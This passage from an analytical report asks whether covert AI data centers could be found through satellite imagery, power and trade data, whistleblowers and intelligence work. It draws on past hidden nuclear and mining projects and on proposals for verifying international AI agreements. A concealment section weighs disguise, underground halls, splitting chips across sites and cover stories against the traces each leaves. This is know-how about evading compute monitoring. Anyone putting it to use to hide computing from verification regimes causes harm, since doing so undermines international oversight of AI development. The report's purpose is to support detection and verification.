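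At 1 MW, the mismatch disappears, because a data center that size might need only one or two chillers. Only 3% of buildings have central chillers, but they include hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices, where one or two would look normal. At 0.1 MW, nothing on the outside is distinctive. Sharper photographs from an aircraft wouldn't help much, because they would only show an ordinary air conditioner more clearly.

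This reasoning is sound, but 10 MW is too precise a boundary. Three of the largest air-cooled chillers can remove 10 MW of heat, so an owner can avoid cooling towers. The 3% figure covers buildings from small shops upward and may not be right for those of about 2,000 square meters. It also applies only to the United States. In Gulf cities, central plants with large clusters of cooling towers supply chilled water to whole districts, and a classifier could easily mistake such a plant for part of a data center.

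The Federation of American Scientists sets a much higher limit of 50 to 100 MW, partly because it allows for data centers inside existing buildings, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW example occupies its own compact building. A search would probably work well only well above 10 MW, where a site needs several halls or an unusually large cooling plant.

A search would also have to sort through many more small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. Many of these data centers don't do AI work, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show which ones do.

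### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a region has a million large buildings, and 1,000 of them are data centers. A classifier catches every data center and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

Correct share = data centers flagged ÷ (data centers flagged + other buildings flagged)

The classifier flags 1,000 data centers and 9,990 other buildings, so only 9% of the buildings it flags are data centers. Checking all 10,990 at five minutes each would take one person about 23 working weeks. Applying a second test with the same error rates to only these buildings would leave about 100 false alarms, and 91% of the buildings still flagged would be data centers.

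That calculation includes data centers that are already known. If 990 of the 1,000 are known, the searcher can remove them from the list, but the 10 unreported ones are then a much smaller share of the remaining list than the 1,000 were of the original.

| Search | Data centers flagged | False alarms | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent tests | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
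| Two tests, where the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 1,000 | 2,997 | 25% |
| One test, known data centers removed | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Two independent tests, known data centers removed | 10 | 100 | 9% |

If only 9% of the flagged buildings are data centers, that is good enough at the end of a search, when just 110 buildings would remain and sharp archive images of all of them would cost about $4,400. It is a much bigger problem when thousands of buildings have to be checked.

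The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A different classifier looking at the same image would probably misidentify many of the same buildings. A thermal image taken at night adds new information and would rule out an unheated warehouse, but a hospital or chip factory also runs its cooling at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a running data center may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day. That pattern could distinguish it from an office, though perhaps not from a cold store.

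Each test can also reject real data centers. If 90% of them pass each of two independent tests, only 81% pass both. A searcher who keeps adding tests to reduce false alarms may therefore miss the unreported data center they were looking for.

### What narrows the search

Looking only at new buildings can help as much as a better classifier. Suppose 50,000 of the million buildings are less than five years old, including 500 of the data centers. The same classifier would flag those 500 and 495 other buildings, so about half of the flagged buildings would be data centers, instead of 9%. But the search would miss the other 500 data centers, including any older building where the owner had put AI chips.

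Free images can reveal this kind of change at known sites. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 images to measure a vegetation index called NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves reflect much more near-infrared than red light, so the vegetation index falls when builders clear plants. Janosov compared images from the same season, because fields and forests also change color during the year. Construction caused a detectable, abrupt change at nineteen sites between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen showed a substantial loss of vegetation, with a median fall of 0.35 in the index, and the loss was confined to the sites.

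A search based only on vegetation loss would therefore have missed at least five of the nineteen. It would do worse in a desert, where there is little vegetation to lose. A searcher there would need to look for new roofs and roads or use radar. Janosov also knew where the data centers were. A program that searched without knowing the locations, and flagged every similar change, would also find housing estates, quarries and harvested forests.

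Power supply is another useful filter. A 100 MW site needs a high-voltage line or its own power plant, so a searcher could exclude buildings with neither nearby. This would eliminate few buildings in an industrial suburb, where transmission lines are common, but many in a sparsely populated region. The filter has to allow for buried cables and unmapped lines. Distance to a fiber-optic route is less reliable because most fiber is underground and public maps of it are incomplete.

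### Why a remote site may stand out

A remote region has fewer buildings to confuse with a data center. Suppose 2,000 large buildings have gone up in a thinly populated country in the past five years, and one is an unreported data center. The classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 others along with it. Sharp archive images of all 21 would cost about $840, or $6,300 if the searcher had to order new ones.

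The searcher might not need a classifier, because one person could look at archive images of all 2,000 buildings in about four weeks, at five minutes each. The images would cost $80,000. In an industrial suburb, however, the same data center could be one of thousands of large buildings, some of them factories with similar cooling equipment.

A large building on empty land also needs a road, a power supply and somewhere for the construction workers to live. These can be easier to see in free images than the data hall's equipment. In a suburb, most of this infrastructure is already there or serves the neighbors too.

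Isolation alone doesn't identify a data center, because mines, cement works and military bases also stand on empty land. The archive may have no recent sharp image of a place that few customers have asked to have photographed. A data center next to an existing power station or factory would also stand out much less from its surroundings.

### A test that would settle the question

In a report for the Federation of American Scientists, a trained imagery analyst doubts that analysts could find buildings as generic as data centers from scratch. The report also calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", because a classifier would need many training images and would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial sites.

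Two of the federation's other reasons, that recent sharp images are hard to obtain and that a data center changes little after completion, apply mainly to finished sites. A search for construction avoids much of these problems because it can use free images and covers the months when a site changes most. But generic buildings are still hard to identify, and the earliest stages of construction can be equally hard, as they were at Ajman.

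A blind test could show how serious the problem is. The organizers would choose several regions for which they had a complete list of large data centers, for example from utility records, and withhold the list from the search team. The team would receive only images taken before the first public report of each site, which is possible because the Sentinel-2 archive goes back to 2015. The team would train its classifier on data centers in other countries, to test whether the method works on unfamiliar designs.

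The team would need to find 29 of 29 sites to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such sites. If it missed one, it would need to find 45 of 46. The organizers should report results separately for sites of 10 to 50 MW, 50 to 100 MW and more than 100 MW, since a single average could hide a failure at the smaller sizes. They should also count false alarms and record how long after land clearing the team flagged each site.

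If the team found nearly all the sites above 100 MW, with about ten false alarms for each one found, the federation's doubts would no longer apply to sites of that size. If it missed most of them, or raised thousands of false alarms for each one it found, searching without a tip-off would be impractical for anyone relying on public images.

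## How long did other hidden building projects stay hidden?

Nobody has publicly exposed a large AI data center that its owner built in secret, so the closest evidence comes from other hidden projects. In the seven cases below, the first public disclosure came between about one and sixteen years after construction began, with a median of about three years. A large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so one that stayed secret for three years would probably be running by then.

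Foreign governments often knew about a project before the public did, so the table gives both dates where possible. The start dates are approximate because most come from analysts who reviewed old images after the project was disclosed.

| Project | Building began | First known detection by a foreign government | First public disclosure | Delay from start to disclosure | What gave it away to the public | Size |
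|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2001 | About December 2001 | August 2002 | 8 to 19 months | An exiled opposition group | Nearly 100,000 m² |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2002 to 2004 | 2006 | September 2009 | 5 to 8 years | An announcement by three Western governments | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges |
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | About 2001 | 2006, as an unexplained building | September 2007 | About 6 years | An Israeli air strike | One main building, about 50 m square |
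| Kangson, North Korea (suspected enrichment) | About 2002 | Date not public | May 2018 | About 16 years | A think tank's report | Main hall about 50 × 110 m |
| Yumen, China (missile silos) | Early 2020 | Date not public | June 2021 | About 15 months | Commercial satellite images | About 120 silos |
| Xinjiang, China (detention camps) | Spring 2017 | Date not public | Late 2017; locations from May 2018 | About a year for the first locations | Witnesses, tenders and images | At least 268 new compounds by 2020 |
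| Bhutan (state bitcoin mines) | 2020 | None known | April 2023 | 2 to 3 years | Bankruptcy records | Four sites, perhaps 100 to 420 MW |

### Natanz and Fordow

Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Iran began building its main enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programs, though some histories put the start around 2000.

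On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It said front companies were buying the materials and equipment (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

The US government already knew about Natanz. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2007) cites December 2002 reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that images and procurement data had led US intelligence to suspect an enrichment plant there about a year earlier. In mid-2002, the United States also gave the site's precise coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

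The opposition group found the right place but mistook the plant for a fuel factory. Corey Hinderstein, then at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington think tank, was the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant that December, four months after the discovery. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003.

Natanz was a large target, with an area of nearly 100,000 square meters (Carnegie Endowment, 2003), about the same as Khazna's planned data center in Ajman. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* describes three underground buildings and six above ground. Iran dug the underground halls from the surface and covered them later, so they were easiest to see during construction.

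Fordow, the second plant, stayed secret much longer, partly because Iran built it into a mountain. The United States, Britain and France revealed it on September 25, 2009, when construction was already well advanced, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. Iran said it had begun work in 2007. The IAEA replied that satellite photographs showed construction from 2002, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported, and US officials said they had first detected the site in 2006.

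Anyone with an internet connection could have seen part of Fordow before then. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, by Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, identifies tunnel entrances in Google Earth images from June 2004 and March 2005. But mines, bunkers and ammunition stores also have tunnel entrances, and these showed no sign of centrifuges.

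Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, found no construction in an image from June 10, 2006, but renewed activity in one from June 17, 2007. He concluded that Iran began building the enrichment plant between those dates, which would be 27 to 39 months before the disclosure. He thought the earlier tunnels probably weren't yet part of that project.

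An archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in 2018 later complicated this account. According to ISIS's *Summary of Report The Fordow Enrichment Plant aka Al Ghadir*, the documents show that the site had belonged to Iran's earlier nuclear weapons program, under the name Al Ghadir, and that Western intelligence hadn't known this. The images had dated the digging fairly well, but analysts needed the documents to learn what the tunnels were for.

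An Iranian opposition group may have named Fordow long before Western governments did. According to an opinion article from Common Dreams (2012), the MEK, an armed group linked to the National Council of Resistance, drew attention to the site at a press conference in December 2005. If so, almost four years passed between the public tip-off and public confirmation. The MEK had an interest in accusing Iran, so outsiders had reason to want better evidence.

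### Al Kibar and Kangson

Syria began building a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates around 2001, with North Korean help. In April 2008, US intelligence officials described how they had found it. They had received indications in 2005 of a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria, and in 2006 they picked out a large unexplained building in satellite images. They became confident that it was a reactor only in spring 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside it. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, and press reports of a nuclear target soon followed.

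The builders had tried to hide the reactor from satellite analysts by adding outer walls and a false roof to conceal its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and by burying the pipes that would carry cooling water from the river. The reactor would have produced about 25 MW of heat, as much as a medium-sized data center. It never started, so nobody learned whether analysts could have detected it from warm water in the Euphrates.

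Kangson, near Pyongyang, has the longest delay in the table. Builders had finished the outside of its main hall by about 2003. The Washington Post described the suspected enrichment plant in May 2018, citing work by ISIS, and other researchers published its location that July. The hall stands in a built-up area and could pass for an ordinary factory. Some specialists later argued that it might only make centrifuge parts. Photographs that North Korea released in September 2024, more than twenty years after the hall was built, made enrichment there seem much more likely, because the IAEA judged them consistent with Kangson's main building.

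### Missile silos and detention camps in China

The silos near Yumen, in the desert of Gansu province, are the best example of outsiders finding a secret project in images. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis, searched commercial images of deserts in northern China and found about 120 construction sites spread over more than 1,000 square kilometers. Many had inflatable domes over them, which Eveleth could recognize because China had used similar ones while building silos at a training area. The Washington Post reported the finding on June 30, 2021.

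A month later, the Federation of American Scientists announced that it had found a second silo field, near Hami in Xinjiang. This find is consistent with the federation's doubt that analysts could find data centers from scratch, because identical domes at regular intervals in an empty desert are much more distinctive than a few large buildings with pale roofs. US Strategic Command suggested that it had known about the silos before the researchers published, but did not say for how long.

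The government of Xinjiang began greatly expanding its detention camps in spring 2017. Former detainees and relatives described the camps to journalists and human rights groups that year. In May 2018, Shawn Zhang, a student in Canada, began publishing the camps' locations, using government construction tenders to decide where to look in satellite images.

Journalists at BuzzFeed News then noticed that the Chinese service Baidu Maps censored known camps by displaying blank tiles when users zoomed in. They mapped the blank tiles across Xinjiang, kept about 50,000 that lay near towns and roads, and compared the locations with uncensored images from other companies. In August 2020 they reported 268 new compounds. The blank tiles also covered power plants, military bases and other industrial sites, so the journalists had to check the images for walls, watchtowers and guard posts.

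### Bhutan's bitcoin mines

Bhutan's cryptocurrency mines are the closest parallel to a secret data center, because the government put power-hungry computers in a remote and mountainous country without announcing them. The mines belong to the state's investment company, Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), which also manages Bhutan Power Corporation, Bhutan Telecom and Bank of Bhutan (Lim 2025, *‘Size does not matter’*). The utility that had to connect the mines was therefore in the same group as the mines, which made it easier to keep them quiet.

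Published accounts disagree about when Bhutan began mining Bitcoin. *Tiny Bhutan may already be a massive Bitcoin whale* (Hoffman, 2023) gives 2017, The World's *A tiny Himalayan nation's big crypto gamble* (2025) gives 2018, and Lim gives 2019. *Gambling to develop* (Yusuf, 2026) says DHI started buying equipment in 2019 and mining in 2020, while the IMF's *Bhutan 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024) says DHI's 420 MW facility began mining in 2022.

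The Bhutanese's *DHI confirms that it is mining Digital Assets* reports that DHI said it entered the business when a bitcoin cost around $5,000. This doesn't establish the start date, because the price was near that level at some point in each year from 2017 to 2020. Small trials may also have come well before the large mines. The best starting point for measuring how long the mines stayed hidden is 2020, when satellite images suggest that earth-moving began.

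The project greatly increased Bhutan's imports. According to Forbes figures cited by ThePrint, Bhutan imported $1.1 million of computer chips in 2020 and $51 million in 2021. Hoffman gives about $142 million for 2022. The trade database OEC lists computers as Bhutan's largest import that year, at $149 million, of which $138 million came from China. The total is about $190 per person, in a country with a GDP per head of less than $4,000.

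In January 2019, Bhutan's central bank introduced rules for testing cryptocurrency mining, partly to see whether the country's cheap electricity and cool climate made mining a good investment. An analyst who connected these rules with the later imports could have guessed what the computers were for.

The central bank's accounts were less helpful because the reserves first reported for December 2021 did not reflect its lending to DHI. Between August 2020 and April 2022, the bank lent DHI $539 million by buying DHI securities, equal to about 40% of its reserves before the loan. The World Bank's *Bhutan Development Update* (2024) reports that the December 2021 figure was later corrected from $1.437 billion to $970 million, so the original was almost 50% too high.

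Economists noticed the strain on Bhutan's economy before the public knew the cause. In August 2022, Asia News Network's *Is Bhutan’s economy headed for a similar economic crisis like Sri Lanka?* described rising imports and shrinking reserves. The IMF says DHI disclosed the mining investment only in April 2023, eight months later.

Bhutan's hydropower exports also fell, from 14.6% of GDP in fiscal year 2020/21 to 9.2% in 2022/23. The World Bank attributes the recent decline to greater domestic use, including by the cryptocurrency mines. But a dry year or a delay at a new dam could also reduce exports, so a fall alone isn't proof of hidden mining.

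None of these signs exposed the mines. Two American cryptocurrency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, went bankrupt in 2022, and their court records named DHI as a customer. Forbes reported this in mid-April 2023, and DHI then confirmed that it was mining bitcoin. On May 3, DHI (2023) announced a partnership with Bitdeer, a mining company based in Singapore and listed in New York. Bitdeer's filings already described a planned 100 MW site in Bhutan, so the country's role in mining would soon have become public anyway, though the filings might not have revealed the state's own mines.

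Forbes published the locations of four sites seven months later, in November 2023, as summarized in Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). Forbes used images from Planet Labs, SatVu and Google Earth, and information from people who knew about Bhutan's investments. The images showed long rectangular mining units, cooling equipment, transformers and high-capacity power lines from hydroelectric plants. DHI confirmed that it had mines but declined to discuss their locations.

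Terrain hid Bhutan's bitcoin mines from people on the ground much better than from satellites. ForkLog's *Forbes reveals the locations of Bhutan’s bitcoin farms* describes one near the Dochula Pass that drivers on a busy highway couldn't see through the forest. Another was near a high school in the Dagana district. The largest was beside the country's first paved road but behind rugged ground. It was on the site of Education City, a $1 billion project that Bhutan abandoned in 2014, and could use the roads, bridges, water pipes and power lines left there.

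Construction of the mine at Education City began around December 2021. The news about DHI came out 16 months later, in April 2023, and the mine's location became public 23 months after construction began, so the mine was probably running before outsiders knew where it was. The first earth-moving for the project as a whole took place 28 to 39 months before the April 2023 disclosure.

The size of the mines is uncertain. ForkLog repeats the journalists' suggestion that the state mines might be less powerful than Bitdeer's, whose first site had a capacity of about 100 MW. The chip imports also suggest that the mines were relatively small. If a mining machine cost $6,000 and drew 3.25 kilowatts, the $193 million of imports that Hoffman reports would have bought about 32,000 machines, drawing around 105 MW. The IMF's figure of 420 MW, about 17% of Bhutan's total generating capacity, may describe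 the capacity of the electrical connection or include equipment that arrived later.

Bhutan also had much less reason for secrecy than Iran or Syria. Mining bitcoin broke no treaty, and DHI confirmed the business within weeks of the first report. A government that expected sanctions or an attack would probably have avoided foreign lenders and publicly listed partners, and denied any reports.

### How often did images make the discovery?

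Satellite images led to the first public disclosure in only one of the seven cases, Yumen. Exiles revealed Natanz, and governments revealed Fordow after keeping their evidence secret for years. A bombing exposed Al Kibar. In Xinjiang, researchers used images to locate and count camps that witnesses had already described, and in Bhutan they used them to locate bitcoin mines whose owner had already confirmed that they existed.

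Images played a larger part in what governments knew. US analysts combined them with procurement data at Natanz and with other intelligence at Al Kibar, which helped them decide where to look or identify what they were seeing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that IAEA inspectors also rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies when they look for undeclared nuclear facilities.

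Better satellites may change this pattern. The first commercial satellite with one-meter resolution was launched in 1999, and *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) reports that groups of small satellites can now photograph the entire planet daily. Yumen, the only project discovered from images alone, is one of the two most recent in the table. But the other is Bhutan's, and nobody found its mines through the daily images of its forests.

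### The projects missing from the table

A project that nobody has found can't appear in the table, so the delays are a lower bound on how long hidden projects typically stay hidden. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a hidden project has a probability *p* of being found each year. After *n* years:

Share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If governments started 100 hidden projects five years ago and *p* is 20%, the world would know about 67 of them. Those 67 would have an average delay of about 2.6 years, counting a discovery in the first year as one year. The average for all 100 would be five years, because the 33 that are still secret would take longer to find. The gap would be wider for projects that are harder to find.

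Baker allows for the same problem in nuclear inspections, writing that the strongest inspection systems have had no *known* major failures. Earlier systems concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and its inspection record would have looked clean until the discovery.

Other missing cases would lower the median. If neighbors or journalists expose a project while workers are still clearing the land, it never becomes famous as a secret and is left out of tables like this one. The dates of government detection can also be too late, because intelligence agencies seldom reveal when they first noticed something. Outsiders know that the United States suspected Natanz in 2001 only because a journalist reported it. Seven famous cases can't show which of these biases is larger, so the median of three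 years is a rough indication at best.

### Where the comparison with data centers is weak

Most of these projects used far less electricity than a large data center. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would need well under 1 MW, so Iran didn't have to build a large substation or cooling plant for them. Göttsche and Glaser cite research that found centrifuge plants harder to detect by sampling air, water or soil than any other nuclear activity. A 100 MW data center would give analysts much more to look for. Al Kibar and Bhutan are closer to a data center in power and heat, and both still went several years without public exposure.

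Nuclear programs also depend on a small number of specialists whom intelligence agencies can follow, recruit or hack. A data center mostly needs electricians, builders and technicians, and the people who train AI models can work from another country, so it may have fewer insiders whom a foreign agency is already watching. But it would probably need foreign suppliers for its chips and cooling equipment, and the suppliers' employees could reveal the project.

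Buying AI chips would leave a much larger financial trace than buying Bhutan's machines did. Equipping a site with 100 MW of IT power would cost $2.6 billion, almost five times DHI's loan and nearly all of Bhutan's annual GDP at the time. Bhutan could buy its machines openly from a Chinese manufacturer, while advanced AI chips come from a few companies and are subject to export controls. A small country would probably need a foreign government or company to pay for such a site, and the purchases might then appear only in the backer's records.

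Bitcoin's public ledger helped outsiders study Bhutan's mines after they were exposed. The analytics company Arkham valued DHI's cryptocurrency at $1.2 billion in December 2024, The World reports. A data center that trains AI models leaves no such public record. It also can't easily shut down in winter, as DHI's machines do when Bhutan's rivers are low, without delaying the training.

Governments have searched for secret nuclear sites for decades, using satellites, informants and inspectors, but nobody was known to be searching Bhutan for computers. The nuclear sites stayed hidden despite determined searches because their signals were weak. Bhutan's computers gave off a strong signal, but few people had any reason to look for it.

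## Would a large covert data center in a remote country be noticed?

An intelligence service watching the country would probably notice a large covert data center before it had run for long, but the public might not hear of it for years. Both judgments are inferences, because there is no known case to check them against.

### The case

Suppose somebody spends one to three years building a site with 100 MW of IT power in a thinly populated country that has few journalists and publishes little data. The site would draw about 130 MW in total and hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would cost about $3.8 billion at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

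This is a useful amount of computing, though far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the largest training run of late 2027 will need about 2.5 million. The hidden site could therefore repeat the largest projects of 2025, but it would have only 4% of the capacity a leading company might use two years later. If the world has about 33 million H100-equivalents, the site would hold 0.3% of them.

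Building a large covert data center would take hundreds of people. In July 2025, about 3,000 workers were on site at the Abilene campus, which should reach 1,200 MW. At the same ratio, a site that draws 130 MW would need about 325 workers. The real number would probably be higher, because small projects tend to need more workers per megawatt and a remote one also needs drivers, cooks and guards.

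### Seen, recognized, attributed, acted on

People can mean four different things when they say that somebody would notice a site.

| Step | What it takes | Who would probably get there first |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the site | A satellite photographs it, or somebody walks past | Residents, then free image archives |
| Recognizing a data center | Somebody connects the cooling plant, the power supply and the purchases | Utility engineers and equipment suppliers, then foreign intelligence services |
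| Tying it to an owner | Contracts, payments, chip records or an insider | Suppliers and banks, then foreign intelligence services |
| Acting | Proof that others accept, and a rule or interest that the site threatens | A government |

Satellites would almost certainly photograph the site, and free images would usually show the cleared land within weeks, even in a cloudy region. But satellites also photographed Bhutan's bitcoin mines, and no outsider is known to have recognized them before court records revealed the business.

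An analyst with only images usually couldn't recognize the site as a data center until the cooling plant appeared. If the covert site followed the same pattern as Abilene, an analyst already watching it would have roughly three to eight months' warning. A tip-off about an order for large transformers could come a year earlier.

Finding the owner can take even longer. Epoch AI points out that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the computers, even at well-known American data centers.

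### Hard to hide, or impossible to rule out?

Epoch AI argues that large data centers are hard to hide because of their workforce as well as the size of their cooling equipment. A gigawatt-scale site involves thousands of construction workers from several organizations, and nobody can vet them all. Epoch AI therefore calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt." However, its argument concerns sites roughly ten times as large as the one considered here, in places where journalists can talk to the workers.

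The number of people involved still matters at 100 MW. If each of 500 workers had a 0.1% chance of telling an outsider about the site during construction, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would tell is 39%. At 1% per worker, it would be over 99%. With only 50 carefully chosen workers at 0.1% each, it would be 5%. The per-worker probabilities are invented, and workers who all fear the same police force don't act independently, but the example shows why a small, loyal workforce makes a site much easier to keep secret.

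Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They rate satellite surveillance as effective at both sizes if the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If the owner does, they rate it as only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at 10,000. These ratings are expert judgments rather than test results, and they say active concealment needs more research.

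These positions are closer than they sound. If outsiders had a 90% chance of finding such a site, Epoch AI would be right that the site was hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten would be right that nobody could rule one out. A 90% chance might be enough for an investor but not for a government that had agreed to limit its own AI in return for the same restraint from a rival.

Researchers who study such agreements tend to plan for a determined cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics of verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, they would look for hidden sites with satellites, aircraft, power data, whistleblowers and human intelligence. Two of the other proposals include no method of finding them.

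Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely much less on satellite images. They treat images and open-source intelligence as supplements, because a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to find with either. To find undeclared computing, they rely more on chip tracking, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

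Several of these measures work less well in a remote country. Inspectors can interview staff only if the government lets them in, and a whistleblower program works best when inspectors can meet employees regularly. Intelligence agencies need no permission, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people who could reveal a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, but a future project might need far fewer engineers.

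Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to come before a country gains a meaningful advantage. They identify five methods that a government could use without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They also name a way to evade each one, and argue that governments should combine the methods so that each covers gaps in the others. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends using satellite images alongside other tools.

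Wasil and colleagues also propose paying for information, modeled on a US program that gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers received $83 million. A covert data center might not lead to a fine, in which case governments would have to fund the reward themselves. A reward of $83 million would be about 2% of the cost of this site and far more than most construction workers could earn in a lifetime.

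### Even the optimists expect some hidden chips

In November 2025, MIRI, a nonprofit research institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, answered the objection that countries would cheat. Its reply combines satellite and power analysis with supplier audits, inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of chip factories. Its author is optimistic that governments could find the vast majority of existing chips, but guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. That number should fall as the hidden chips wear out.

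The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a similar view in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China jointly monitor AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives the main assumptions. Inspectors locate 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they are in huge data centers and the rest through sales records. China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to develop military AI. The project calculates that this covert work would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

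Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. They conclude that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects run openly.

The table converts these percentages to chips, using the rough world total of 33 million H100-equivalents for late 2026.

| Source | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
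|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that nobody could trace to an owner after further research | About 1 million |
| *Introducing Plan A* | The 1.5% that one country hides | About 500,000 |
| Rodriguez and Cox | The 1% outside large, declarable sites | About 330,000 |
| MIRI | Chips that slip through monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 |

All four allow for a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although MIRI's range also includes much smaller amounts. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have probably already moved more than that into China. MIRI and the AI Futures Project are optimistic mainly because they expect the hidden share to be too small to matter, and much less because they expect every site to be found.

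The AI Futures Project, as quoted in a reader's comment on its blog, estimates a less than 10% chance in its scenario that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. The chance of staying undetected could be much higher. For example, it could be almost 50% if a project that stayed hidden had only a 20% chance of progressing fast enough.

The same reader objects that a country might cheat even without hoping to win, because the agreement would slow its rival and the covert project would cost it little in comparison. The objection has some merit, but it ignores what the country would lose if it were caught.

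MIRI's reply and Plan A mostly concern cheating by countries that have joined an agreement. A remote country that never joined would not have to declare its data centers or accept inspections. In Plan A, the other countries accept the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits, but *Introducing Plan A* treats their participation as a courtesy because they can't do much with AI on their own. This seems too relaxed if one of them could host a data center for somebody else.

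### What concealment costs and what trace it leaves

Baker and colleagues argue that concealment usually costs more and requires more accomplices, so hiding a site from satellites makes it more likely that someone will inform on the owner. For example, the owner of an underwater data center might need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's staff could talk. The table applies the same reasoning to four broad approaches. Its entries are mostly inferences from how data centers work.

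| Approach | Main cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise as another kind of building | Extra structures, and possibly worse cooling | A factory that ships no product, or too much power for the apparent purpose |
| Underground building | Excavation, ventilation and a longer schedule | Heaps of rock, tunnel entrances, and warm air or water at the surface |
| Splitting among small sites | Duplicate equipment and staff, and slower links between chips | More landlords, suppliers and insiders |
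| Cover story | Little money, but constant consistency | Claims that outsiders can check |

Disguise mainly delays recognition, as it did at Syria's reactor. A data center is harder to disguise because it must still release its heat, though Wasil and colleagues suggest that an owner could disguise one as a power plant.

**Underground building** hides the halls but not the digging. If 100 MW of equipment needs 20,000 square meters of floor in caverns 8 meters high, workers have to remove 160,000 cubic meters of rock. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more space, which makes 240,000 cubic meters, or 16,000 truckloads of 15 cubic meters each. A heap 5 meters high would cover almost 5 hectares, or about 480 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Analysts could easily mistake the heap for mine waste, though, just as they could mistake Fordow's tunnel entrances for those of a mine.

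Instruments near an underground site could pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten class this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. An owner could also dampen the vibrations.

**Splitting** the chips among several sites makes each site harder to recognize but gives searchers more chances to find one. If an owner uses 20 sites and each has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 33%. One exposed site could lead investigators to the others through a shared supplier or bank account. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) introduces research on this problem. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so an owner would have to split 100,000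 H100s into at least 6,250 clusters to stay within the limit.

Cover stories may be the most serious problem in a remote country, because the builder doesn't have to hide anything physical. A government could announce a national cloud service or a bitcoin mine, and the substation, chillers and imported computers would all be consistent with it. Outsiders would then have to check what the site was used for. Baker and colleagues note that anyone can quickly verify a bitcoin mine's output, so that claim would be fairly easy to check. A government cloud service has no comparable public output.

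Buyers of chips face a similar trade-off. Wasil and colleagues mention using older or locally made chips to avoid customs checks, and shell companies to avoid financial checks. But less efficient chips make the site more conspicuous because they need more power and cooling. At the 480 H100-equivalents per MW of Huawei's Horinger campus, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 208 MW of IT power, with roughly twice the cooling and power supply of a site using more efficient chips.

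### A suspicion without evidence

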